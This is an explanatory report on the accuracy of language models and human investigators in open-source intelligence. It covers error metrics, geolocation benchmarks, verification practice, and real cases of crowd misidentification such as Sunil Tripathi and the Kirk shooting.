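# How Reliable Are Language Models at Open-Source Intelligence? Errors About Places, People and Facilities

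## What does a language model do in open-source intelligence?

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the work of answering a specific question from information that anyone can obtain, free or for a fee, such as social media posts, photographs, news reports, public records and satellite images. In its *IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, officially defines OSINT as intelligence that comes only from public or commercial information and meets a stated need. General staffs already practiced it in the late 19th century by systematically reading adversaries' newspapers. Language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text on request, now do part of the work. Some of them, called vision-language models, also take images as input. A model that chooses and runs tools such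 as web search over several steps is called an agent.

Public material becomes intelligence only when someone checks the source, works out what the material means and gets the result to a person who needs it. *The rise of open-source intelligence* (Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi, 2025) gives the example of photos of destroyed tanks from the war in Ukraine. Someone who reposts such a photo with the name of the Telegram channel it came from has only passed on information. The paper also notes that the material is almost always second-hand, because somebody else collected it for another purpose. An analyst therefore usually starts from a stranger's account of what something is, and that account may be wrong before a language model processes it.

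### From a video to a finding

In an invented example, a short video on a messaging channel shows a two-storey building with its front wall missing. The caption, in the local language, says the building is Dr. Ilya Maren's clinic in Dorvik and that a strike hit it that morning. An analyst wants to know which building it is, whose it is, and what it was used for on the day of the strike.

The steps that lead from the post to a written finding are called a pipeline. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found plenty of work on collection and analysis but much less on verification and reporting. Only one OSINT system in those studies had a measured end-to-end rate of invented content.

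The chain begins with collection. An agent turns the analyst's question into search queries, runs them, reads the results and searches again. When the target is a person, the agent may go straight to that person's profiles. The pipeline in *Social-HUMINT* (2026), for example, scrapes Facebook and LinkedIn and has model agents parse the raw pages. With the Dorvik video, the danger at this stage is that the agent may find only a repost, with the reposter's caption and date, and miss the original, which showed a different town two years earlier.

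Next the model translates the caption and extracts a person (Ilya Maren), a place (Dorvik), a type of building (clinic) and a time (this morning). These are routine jobs for language models. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) lists sorting social media posts, extracting names, translating and summarising foreign news, and drafting reports. Small errors at this step can do damage later. The local word for "clinic" might also cover a pharmacy, and "Dr. Maren's clinic" might mean the one he owns, the one where he works or the one that bears his name. Earlier work had also shown that a model's output shifts with the language and framing of a report. Partly for that reason, Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested models on violent events in Cameroon and Nigeria against the records of ACLED, a project that catalogues armed conflict.

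Linking matches the extracted names to actual places and people. In *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026), a model tags the place names in a document, then an agent takes each name with its surrounding text, queries the GeoNames database and selects coordinates. If the country has two places called Dorvik, the agent has to choose between them. For people, linking means entity resolution, or deciding whether two records refer to the same person. *Social-HUMINT* merges a person's LinkedIn and Facebook data by rules that favour each site where it is strongest. Such a rule can determine which job title to keep, but whether both profiles belong to the same Ilya Maren is a separate question, and a wrong answer causes errors in every later step.

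A vision-language model can also estimate where the video was filmed, a task called geolocation, from visual cues such as vegetation, soil, terrain, signs, road markings and architecture. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GeoGuesser Bench* that many of these cues are ambiguous on their own, so a precise answer usually needs several together. The model may therefore choose a region that merely looks similar. If the prompt includes the caption, the word "Dorvik" may also steer the visual guess. This error is harder to notice because the guess then appears to confirm the caption independently.

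Corroboration has the same problem on a larger scale. The agent finds three news sites that report a strike on a clinic in Dorvik, and a medical register that lists Dr. Maren at an address there. If all three sites took the story from the original caption, the analyst has one source that looks like three, which is called circular reporting. The register may also be years out of date.

Last, the model writes: "A strike this morning destroyed Dr. Ilya Maren's clinic in Dorvik." The sentence omits that the name came from a caption, the town from a database lookup and the word "clinic" from an old register. Readers can also see a summary before they see the evidence. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a language model adds a high-level summary to each web tip in US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's tip line so that analysts get the gist before they review the details.

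### Place, person and use

Misattribution means attaching the wrong place, person or use to a piece of evidence. Suppose the building is actually in the northern Dorvik, belongs to the physician Ilya Maren and was a working clinic on the morning of the strike.

A place error puts the clinic in the southern Dorvik, so a relief team drives to the wrong town even though the owner and function are right. A person error keeps the correct clinic and coordinates but attaches the phone number and photograph of another Ilya Maren, a militia officer, and a border official later stops the wrong man. A facility-use error identifies the right building and owner but describes the clinic as a weapons store, perhaps because an old post mentioned trucks outside. A reader may then conclude that the strike was lawful, or plan another one.

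A good score on one of these tasks is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model does the other two. A model can locate a building to within ten metres and still fail to identify what it is used for. The correct answer about a facility's use also depends on the date, since clinics close and barracks become schools. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raised this kind of question about facility use. In practice, though, one error will often lead to another. An agent that has picked the southern Dorvik will search southern records and may well find a southern Maren.

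### What an error rate counts

A model might be given 100 such videos and asked to name the town in each. It may abstain, meaning that it declines to answer instead of guessing. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) describes how to score the results. Of N questions, the model gets C right and W wrong and abstains on the rest. The rate of wrong answers is W/N per question asked and W/(C+W) per answer given. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, (C+W)/N, and the rate per question equals the rate per answer multiplied by coverage.

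| Invented model, 100 videos | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong per question asked | Wrong per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Declines 20 at random | 56 | 24 | 20 | 24% | 30% |
| Declines 20, mostly hard ones | 65 | 15 | 20 | 15% | 19% |

In the middle row, the model declines questions at random, which cuts errors per question from 30% to 24%. The error rate per answer doesn't change, so an analyst who receives an answer is as likely to be misled as before. The rate per answer falls only when the model declines the questions it would have got wrong.

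Two models can answer nearly the same share of questions correctly but differ widely in how many they get wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined 52%. The older model gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Counting only the questions each model answered, the newer one was still wrong 54% of the time, against 76% for the older one.

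Abstaining can also lose right answers. Şenol had eleven models list the information each question required, rate their support for it and answer only above a set threshold. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, and from 13.1% to 10.3% of the answers given. Right answers fell from 86.9% to about 79% of all questions, so the models lost roughly two right answers for every wrong one they avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and it probably is when the answer could put a name on a watch list.

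Geolocation scores also hide whether a model guessed badly or declined to answer. Mao and colleagues placed agents at 80 street-level locations and scored their guesses from 0 to 5,000 by how close they were, with 0 for no answer. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points and GPT-5.4 averaged 4,221, but GPT-5.2 answered for only about 23 of the 80 locations and averaged 4,324 on those. This comparison is loose, because the 23 may have been easy ones. The scoring rule made any guess better than no answer, but in a real investigation declining might have been the right choice.

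Rates with the same name can also measure different things. Şenol uses "hallucination rate" for wrong answers per question asked. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, uses it for the share of failed questions on which the model gave an unsupported answer when it should have declined. If declined questions count as failures, the bottom row of the table has a rate of 15% by the first definition and 43% by the second.

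The error rate also depends on whether one counts individual claims or whole findings. The Dorvik finding contains three claims, about a place, a person and a use. If each is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are unrelated, 27% of such findings contain at least one error. If the errors always occur together, only 10% do. A report with twenty unrelated claims at the same rate has an 88% chance of containing an error. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models from 2025 to describe a person or thing and include three specific facts. Among the larger commercial models, about 40% of the descriptions had one fact wrong and another 19% had two or three, with a missing fact counting as wrong. So 59% of the descriptions contained an error, although only between 26% and 32% of the facts were wrong.

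### Precision, recall and calibration

The answer to some OSINT questions is a list. Suppose Dr. Maren has five social media accounts, and a model returns four accounts, three of which are his. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, here three out of four. Recall is the share of the true answers that the model finds, here three out of five. When each question has a single answer, precision is one minus the error rate among the answers given. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses precision this way for models that may abstain. Recall is harder to measure because someone must already know about all five accounts, which nobody does outside a test.

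Studies often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is their harmonic mean. For the accounts, it is 0.67. *CyberThreat-Eval* cites chatbots that reached an F1 of up to 0.94 at sorting security-related posts on Twitter. That is a good score for sorting, but it doesn't measure whether the names in those posts lead to the right people.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it reports 90% confidence in each of a hundred locations, about ninety should be right; if only sixty are, it is overconfident. A model that always reports 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated despite being inaccurate, and its user at least knows to check everything. The confidence figure a model produces on request may also not be a probability. Şenol uses the models' self-ratings only to adjust how often they answer.

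### Who acts on the results

Intelligence agencies disclose little about their systems. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study by the British campaign group, had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and public statements. The best-documented cases are American, and several involve both open and secret sources or an unspecified type of AI.

US Customs and Border Protection has a tool that translates text, recognises images and proposes possible matches on travellers, whom officers may then select for further inspection. DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, the tool's entry in a 2025 government inventory, does not mention a language model, but it classifies the tool as high-impact. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), that label means the output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant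 effect on rights or safety. The entry says that an officer reviews every result and that the output is never the sole basis for a decision. The tool has been in operation since January 2025, although its pre-deployment testing is still marked as in progress. The only error listed under "potential impacts" is a mislabelled object, even though the tool also proposes matches on people.

Visa decisions are another use. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) reported AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts to find apparent support for Hamas or other designated terror groups. The government reportedly revoked or terminated thousands of student visas under the policy that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations*.

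CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no human took part in the writing. Neither article makes clear whether the report drew on open sources.

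Military decisions have the least room for error. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform that the US military used to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. Maven combines military sensor feeds on classified networks, so it is more a related system than an example of OSINT, but the work is divided in a similar way. Image-recognition software labels objects in drone and satellite pictures, a language model answers analysts' questions and looks for patterns across thousands of those labels, and human analysts are responsible for checking that the labels are right.

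## How do human investigators check their findings, and where do they fail?

Human analysts who check a language model's output mostly use verification methods that open-source investigators developed for checking strangers' posts. The UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is a widely used guide written for investigators who may have to defend their findings in court. Under it, they examine who published an item, whether anyone altered the file and whether the content fits other evidence, and then compare the answers. Amnesty International has a shorter checklist of eight questions, which the training site Advocacy Assembly reproduces. The first is whether the content is original, and the last is whether investigators are looking after themselves.

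### Finding the earliest copy

Investigators often begin with a reverse image search. They upload a picture, or a screenshot from a video, to a tool such as Google or TinEye to find web pages that contain it. PolitiFact (2026) gives an example from the first weeks of the war in Iran. An X user posted a photo of soldiers with their guns drawn and wrote that the Lebanese army and Hezbollah had just captured several Israeli towns, including Zarit. A search found the same photo on Reuters, where it showed a Hezbollah exercise in May 2023. Other users linked a video of a huge explosion to the war, but it came from a 2015 warehouse accident in the Chinese city of Tianjin.

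If investigators find a copy of a photo that is older than the event it supposedly shows, the claim is false, since a photo from 2023 can't show a battle in 2026. Finding no older copy doesn't prove the photo is new, because someone may have deleted the original, or people may have shared it in private groups before anyone posted it publicly. OHCHR therefore prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online".

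Investigators also need to check the account that posted the item. Its earlier posts may show whether the owner is in the country. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst in Israel, told PolitiFact that some accounts change identity with each new crisis. The file may contain metadata, such as the time and coordinates of the recording, but social media platforms often remove it.

Investigators now also have to check whether a photo or video came from a camera. PolitiFact compared a video that supposedly showed the sinking of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with real photos of the ship, and the lines on the deck didn't match. People also mistake real photos for fakes. One X account accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-generated picture of a crowd in Tehran, but a photojournalist had taken it.

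### One geolocation from start to finish

Suppose a search finds no older copy of the invented Dorvik video. The analyst still has to locate the building, and there are two towns called Dorvik. It helps to ignore the caption at first to avoid biasing the search. The person filming stands still and pans from the broken front wall across a street with tram tracks, which bend left at a corner. A striped water tower, a factory chimney and a church with two spires rise behind the roofs.

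The tram tracks are the best first clue because only four towns in the region have them, including the northern Dorvik but not the southern one. The analyst follows the tracks through all four towns on satellite images and finds three places where they bend left beside a two-storey building with a flat roof. One of these places is in the northern Dorvik.

An analyst can use the skyline to tell these three bends apart. In one frame the water tower stands exactly behind the left spire, so the camera was somewhere on the straight line through both. In another frame the chimney lines up with the corner of the damaged building, which gives a second line. The analyst draws both lines on a map, and they cross on the pavement opposite the building in the northern Dorvik. No spot at the other two bends gives both alignments.

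An investigator who searches hard enough can find a few matching features almost anywhere. If a region has 4,000 streets and each of three features occurs on one street in ten, about four streets will have all three by chance. With five such features, the expected number falls to 0.04. This calculation assumes that the features are unrelated, but often they aren't. Tram tracks, flat roofs and a certain type of lamp post may all come from the same building programme. A single unusual feature, such as an odd skyline, can be stronger evidence than many ordinary ones.

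The analyst also looks for anything that would rule the location out. Street-level photos match the window spacing and drainpipe position in the video, but they also show a balcony that is missing from it. Those photos are five years old, and a satellite image from last year shows no balcony, which suggests it was removed after the photos were taken. Without that explanation, the analyst would have to drop the match or report it as doubtful.

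Shadows help with the time. A lamp post about 6 metres tall casts a shadow of about 13 metres on level ground. If h is the sun's height above the horizon in degrees, then tan h = 6/13, and h is about 25 degrees. The expected height at a given place and time is

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

Here φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator on that date, and H is 15 degrees for every hour before or after solar noon. The northern Dorvik lies at 48 degrees north, and on 10 March δ is about −4 degrees. For a time three hours from solar noon, the formula gives 25 degrees. The shadow points northwest, so the sun was in the southeast. The solar time was therefore about nine in the morning, which fits the caption.

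The shadow can't confirm the date, though, because the sun takes nearly the same path on 3 October and on 10 March of any other year. Weather records can exclude some days, for example if it rained all morning and the street in the video is dry. In this case the best evidence is a pair of satellite images, which show the front wall standing on 9 March and gone on 11 March.

The last step is independent confirmation, such as another witness's video from a different angle. Three news sites that quote the original caption don't count. PolitiFact suggests asking whether only one video exists of an event that many people should have seen. Even a second video wouldn't show who owned the building or whether it was a working clinic.

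### Records, grades and stated likelihood

Investigators log these steps so that others can repeat them. OHCHR's minimum for evidence in court is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. It also recommends recording who collected the item and computing a hash value, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. The report should explain the methods and mention gaps and any contrary evidence. For the Dorvik video, that means listing the two rejected corners and the missing balcony.

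Intelligence services also grade individual pieces of information. The British Admiralty devised the usual system during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it. A letter from A to E rates the source's reliability, with F for a source that can't be judged. A digit from 1 to 5 rates the information, from "confirmed by other sources" to "improbable", with 6 for information that can't be judged. The Dorvik caption, from an unknown channel, might start as F6. If a second witness's video shows the same damage, the claim that something hit the building could rise to F1, even though the source is still unknown.

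The two grades are supposed to be independent, but people tend to pair them, A with 1 and B with 2. Readers also interpret them unevenly. When US Army captains used the grades in two different tasks in the 1970s, their answers were ambiguous or inconsistent in about a third of cases. Circular reporting can also lead people to give a claim a grade of 1 by mistake.

US intelligence agencies have rules for the finished report as well. Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, which is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to separate what their sources report from their own assumptions and judgments, and to consider other explanations. It also fixes what words of likelihood mean:

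| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. They must not state confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. Under these rules, the Dorvik finding might read: "The damaged building is almost certainly in the northern Dorvik. It was likely a working clinic on 10 March. Our confidence in the second judgment is low, because it depends on a medical register of unknown age." This is longer than the model's one-line summary in the previous section, but readers can see which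 part might be wrong.

A companion ODNI directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires an endnote for every judgment that depends on a source, and the endnote should point to the most original usable source. An analyst who follows this rule will probably notice that the three news sites all lead back to one caption. Agencies must also keep a record of any cited web page for at least a year. But in a crisis, when false claims spread fastest, they may send out a report without its sourcing and add the sourcing within 30 days. According to Federal News Network, ODNI added a standard in December 2024 for citing open-source and commercial information, including the output of generative AI.

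It is unclear how closely analysts follow these rules. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that they rarely use the likelihood scale, because it is cumbersome and much of their best work happens in quick emails and phone calls. Compliance is also hard to judge. When 15 trained raters scored 64 practice reports against criteria from ICD 203, the reliability of a single rater's score was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61. Meeting every rule on sourcing and wording also does not guarantee that a report is correct.

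### Sunil Tripathi and the Boston Marathon bombing

Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, went missing in mid-March 2013. On April 15, two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon. Three days later, the FBI published pictures of two unnamed suspects and asked the public for help. Members of a Reddit forum called "findbostonbombers" were already searching photos of the crowd.

Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'* (2013) recounts that users in one forum thread asked that night whether the missing student was the second bomber. Users posted grainy pictures of Tripathi and the suspect side by side. Angry Asian Man's blog post *Sunil Tripathi is still missing. And is not a bombing suspect* (2013) says the case rested on a vague resemblance and on a Twitter user who claimed to have gone to school with Tripathi and thought the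 suspect looked like him. Some people in the thread objected, partly because of Tripathi's height. Mic's *Sunil Tripathi* dates the first link to Monday. If that is right, people suspected him before the FBI had published any face to compare with his.

Overnight, police chased the two suspects into Watertown, outside Boston, while thousands of people listened to police radio online. A Twitter user wrote that the police had named Tripathi. Alexis Madrigal later went through the radio recording for The Atlantic and found no mention of him, although the New Statesman (2013) had treated the naming the next day as a police mistake and pointed out that Reddit had named him first. Reddit's own guess had therefore probably been repeated as police confirmation. Employees of news organisations, including BuzzFeed and Politico, helped spread the name, according to Mother Jones' *My Innocent Brother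 Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect*.

By morning, NBC and the Associated Press were reporting that the suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, came from a part of Russia near Chechnya. The forum's moderator apologised and asked users to remove links about Tripathi. The forum already had a rule against posting personal information before confirmation. CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) notes that Tripathi was dead before anyone accused him. Brown's rowing team found his body in the water the following week, and dental records confirmed his identity, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sunil Tripathi body found; Brown student was misidentified in Boston bombing*.

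The forum didn't independently confirm its identification. Nobody produced evidence that Tripathi had been in Boston, or any link to the suspects other than his face. Many people can resemble a face in a blurry picture. If one young man in 10,000 looked as much like the suspect as Tripathi did, a region with 500,000 young men would contain 50 of them. His disappearance made him seem a better candidate, but it also meant that he couldn't respond to the accusation. The people who repeated the police claim also failed to check the recording for the moment that would support it.

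He wasn't the only person the crowd misidentified after the bombing. *Sedition Hunters* (Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) reports four misidentifications. Yet members of the same forum also found a picture that seemed to show Dzhokhar Tsarnaev more clearly than those the FBI had released. They could find useful images but had no reliable way to identify the people in them.

### Two false accusations after the Kirk shooting

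On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Police briefly detained an older man, George Zinn, and footage of him spread online. Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, resembled Zinn, according to a fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

X users then circulated Mallinson's name and photo. One post called him a registered Democrat from Utah and said the authorities had confirmed him as the shooter. Another, with more than 992,000 views, cited Fox News, though PolitiFact reports that the rumour may have come from an account impersonating a Fox affiliate. Mallinson was in Toronto, where his daughter told him about the accusation, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025).

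The people who shared these posts didn't trace the claim to its origin. Schenk (2025) did so in *Viral 'Michael Mallinson' Photo Does NOT Match Image of Charlie Kirk Shooting* and found that the authorities hadn't released a name. The pictures also didn't match those from the scene. Even a perfect match would have named someone innocent of the shooting, because Zinn, the man in the footage, wasn't the shooter either.

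A paralegal called Michaela was at home in Washington when Kirk died, but X users accused her as well. She told TRT Balkan that her profile picture had probably come up in searches for another X user, who had posted about Kirk's event. Her accusers skipped entity resolution, which here meant confirming that the woman in the picture owned the account that had posted. Her bank transactions, her phone's location and her roommate all supported her alibi, but she still received threats, and her picture kept circulating after she denied any involvement.

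### The volunteers who identified Capitol rioters

Crowds of volunteers have also done this work well. After rioters stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, a Twitter community called the Sedition Hunters formed to help the FBI identify them. By August 2021 prosecutors had filed more than 575 federal criminal complaints, and Michigan Public (2021) found that the FBI had repeatedly relied on volunteers' tips. *Sedition Hunters* (2021), a workshop paper, quotes an arrest warrant in which the FBI credits the group with suggesting a possible identity for the person in one of its numbered photographs.

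Yu and colleagues collected 321,662 English-language tweets with the community's hashtag, posted by 65,282 users over a year. Only about 8% contained anything new, and the rest were retweets. Most participants did little more than pass material along. In the network of retweets, 63% of accounts were connected to only one other account, and fewer than 2% were connected to more than ten. A few central accounts collected images, combined them into posters and sent them out again.

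The posters asked whether anyone knew the person, and many told people to contact the FBI rather than post names on social media. When people followed this instruction, their wrong guesses went to an investigator instead of the public. Volunteers tracked unnamed people under nicknames such as "lordlonghair" so they could gather more pictures before anyone proposed a name. They kept shared spreadsheets, and one website mapped more than 8,000 videos in chronological order. Another offered face recognition, but its creator kept it from linking faces to names.

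The volunteers also had advantages that the Boston forum lacked. They had months instead of hours, the rioters had filmed themselves from many angles, and the FBI could check tips against records that the public can't see. It is hard to say which of these mattered most. Yu and colleagues credit the group's organisation and its caution about names, but warn that nothing enforced the rule against naming people. The group also made some bold inferences. Police had blocked a tunnel where rioters fought them for three hours, so the group could use a picture of someone going in or out to accuse that person of taking part.

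None of these figures is an accuracy rate. Yu and colleagues measured what people posted and who spread it, but didn't check how many proposed names were right. The more than 840 arrests made by June 2022 resulted from the whole federal investigation. The group may also seem more accurate than it was, because the public doesn't see the wrong tips that the FBI quietly discards. Virginia Tech's *Researchers study the crowdsourced investigation of Jan. 6, 2021* (2023) says that multiple arrests and legal proceedings cite the community's work, which shows that it was useful but not how often it was wrong.

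### What anyone has measured

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for trained open-source investigators on real cases, either for locating photos or for identifying people. Fact-checkers publish the false claims they catch, but there is no count of the ones they miss. Expert players of GeoGuessr, a game about locating street-level images, have measured scores, but they play against a clock and don't have to confirm a location before they answer.

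Comparing faces is the best-measured part of the work, and the results are poor even for professionals. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photos on ID cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else, and they did no better than students on a related test. They could look at a live person, whereas the Boston forum had only grainy pictures. OHCHR warns that untrained people can be inaccurate or prejudicial when they identify someone from an image, and recommends using a forensic specialist. The passport study suggests choosing that specialist by test results, because some officers were very accurate but length of experience didn't predict which ones.

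## How often do models place a photo wrongly?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, leading vision-language models missed the right country for between 3% and 32% of photos. They missed the right spot by more than a kilometre far more often, and in one set they did so for 94% of the photos. The results vary mainly because researchers chose very different photos, so an error rate means little without a description of the photos used.

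### How a model finds a place

Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, who won the 2025 GeoGuessr world championship, worked out where a photo of a country road was taken. A red hipped roof and white walls suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which pointed to northern Portugal or Galicia in Spain. Casapu chose Galicia because the signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal.

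A vision-language model can use the same clues. It learns from a huge number of images paired with text, so it may associate a type of bollard or a skyline with the name of a place. Writing in the photo is often the best clue, because a shop's name can narrow the search to one town. A famous landmark can be enough to identify the place. Without either, the model must combine weaker clues, such as plants and utility poles.

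Some models can also use tools. *GeoVista* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model picks a rectangle in the photo and gets back an enlarged copy of it. The model can then write a search query, read up to ten results and repeat the process until it answers or runs out of turns. *SpotAgent* (Jia, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a photo of fans running onto a football pitch. Without tools, the model interpreted the scene correctly but put it at the wrong ground. With tools, it zoomed in on an amber-and-black kit, searched the web and identified a 2007 match between Wrexham and Boston United, then used the coordinates of the home team's stadium.

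An image-matching program compares the photo with a large collection of pictures whose coordinates are known, and returns the locations of the most similar ones. It can't find a place that is missing from the collection, but it gives the analyst a second picture to compare with the first. A language model can name any place on Earth, but it usually offers only a written explanation.

Jia and colleagues list results for both approaches on Im2GPS3k, a standard set of about 3,000 photos. A matching method from 2017 put 7% of them within 1 km and 56% within 2,500 km. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, put 4% within 1 km and 78% within 2,500 km, although another group measured 9% and 72% for the same model. The language model was much better at finding the right part of the world, but not clearly better at finding the exact spot. G3, a system that gives a language model similar photos from a database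 as hints, reached 17% and 85%. All of these are old or small systems, and larger models do much better on other photos.

### The same model on four sets of pictures

Four research groups tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, could name the country where a photo was taken, so their results show how much the choice of photos matters.

Wang and colleagues used more than 1,100 photos, panoramas and satellite images from 66 countries. They removed famous landmarks because those were too easy, and close-ups of food, indoor rooms and plain landscapes because nobody could place them. An investigator can't exclude images that are impossible to place, so the model would probably do worse in a real case.

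*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used 500 scenes from GeoGuessr, which uses Google Street View. Three expert players named the right country for 90%, 97% and 97% of the scenes they worked on, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, by Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, tested models on private photos, mostly from Europe, that nobody had ever put online, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. Gemini 3 Pro did best, naming the right country for 93% of the photos and the right place or city for 66%. The paper describes 100 photos, but its percentages look as if they were calculated from 41. If the sample was that small, the true rate for place or city could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

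*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains the hardest country test, which is part of a benchmark called EarthWhere. The test gives four possible countries, mostly neighbours, for each of 500 panoramas. The researchers used other models to filter out easy pictures, such as those with national flags or distinctive writing on shopfronts.

| Test of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pictures | Country missed | Finer result |
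|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mixed images, without landmarks or featureless scenes | 3% | 64% within 3 km |
| Talreja and colleagues | Street View scenes | 9% | Not measured |
| Di Gisi and colleagues | Private photos | 15% | 63% right place or city |
| Qian and colleagues | Panoramas with few clues, four choices | 32% | Not measured |

One model made about ten times as many country errors on the hardest set as on the easiest, even though the hardest set was multiple choice.

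Accuracy also falls as the question gets narrower. In 2026, Mao and colleagues tested 23 newer models on the 282 tasks of GeoGuesser Bench, which runs on an offline copy of Street View. The model can turn, zoom and move along the road for up to 40 steps. It must give coordinates in 122 of the tasks and name the street, city, state or country in another 80. In the remaining 80, it must find, read or count things nearby.

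The two models that were best at naming places, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly. The five strongest models named the correct country in 82% to 89% of cases but the correct street in only 27% to 45%. The street figures are based on just 11 questions, so each model got three to five right. In one failure, GPT-5.2 saw a skyline and some roadside businesses and answered "Las Vegas Boulevard South" instead of exploring further.

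The marking was strict, so an answer such as "Kenya or Uganda" counted as wrong even if the photo came from Kenya, although an investigator might find it more useful than a confident guess. No model got more than 35% right on the tasks about nearby objects, which matters because the decisive clue in a real investigation is often a sign around the corner.

### What a distance score hides

For the coordinate tasks, Mao and colleagues used the scoring rule that players have worked out for GeoGuessr:

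S(d) = 5000 exp(−10d/D)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location, and D is about 14,917 km, the diagonal of the rectangle that contains the world map. For a guess 200 km off, 10d/D is 2,000/14,917, or about 0.134. Since exp(−0.134) is about 0.875, the guess scores about 4,370 of 5,000 points.

| Error | Points out of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 4,997 |
| 10 km | 4,967 |
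| 60 km | 4,803 |
| 200 km | 4,373 |
| 1,034 km | 2,500 |

The scoring rule suits a game in which players often guess the wrong continent, but it gives a guess in the wrong town nearby almost as many points as one at the right building. If the two invented towns called Dorvik are 60 km apart, an agent that picks the wrong one still gets 4,803 points, which is more than human champions average.

The human baseline comes from 42 rounds of the GeoGuessr World Cup finals in 2023 and 2024, where the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 on the same rounds, and 4,646 when it couldn't move from the starting point. The comparison is rough because the players had one minute and a map to click on, while the agents had up to 40 steps but no map.

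A score of 4,352 points corresponds to an error of 207 km, and 4,770 points to 70 km. Both scores are averages, which a few terrible or missing answers pull down, so the typical error is smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 had a median score of 4,923 on the championship rounds, or an error of about 23 km. On the 80 locations that the researchers picked themselves, its median score corresponds to about 5 km.

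A low median error can make a model look more reliable than it is. In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested smaller, cheaper models on 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km but a mean error of 1,099 km. It named the right city half the time and got the country wrong 30% of the time. It still did far better than six volunteers with beginner to intermediate experience of the geolocation game, who named the right city in 7% of their rounds.

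### When agents don't answer

Many of the low scores on GeoGuesser Bench came from agents that never gave a location. Across all 23 models, 46% of attempts at the championship rounds and 39% of attempts at the other coordinate tasks scored zero. In about half of these cases, the agent used all 40 steps and didn't answer when asked one last time. In most of the others, the agent declined to answer.

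When agents gave an answer, it was often very accurate. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on 39% of the coordinate tasks, but on the rest it averaged 4,937 points in the championship rounds and 4,963 elsewhere, equivalent to errors of 19 km and 11 km. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 23 of 122 tasks but scored close to full marks on those.

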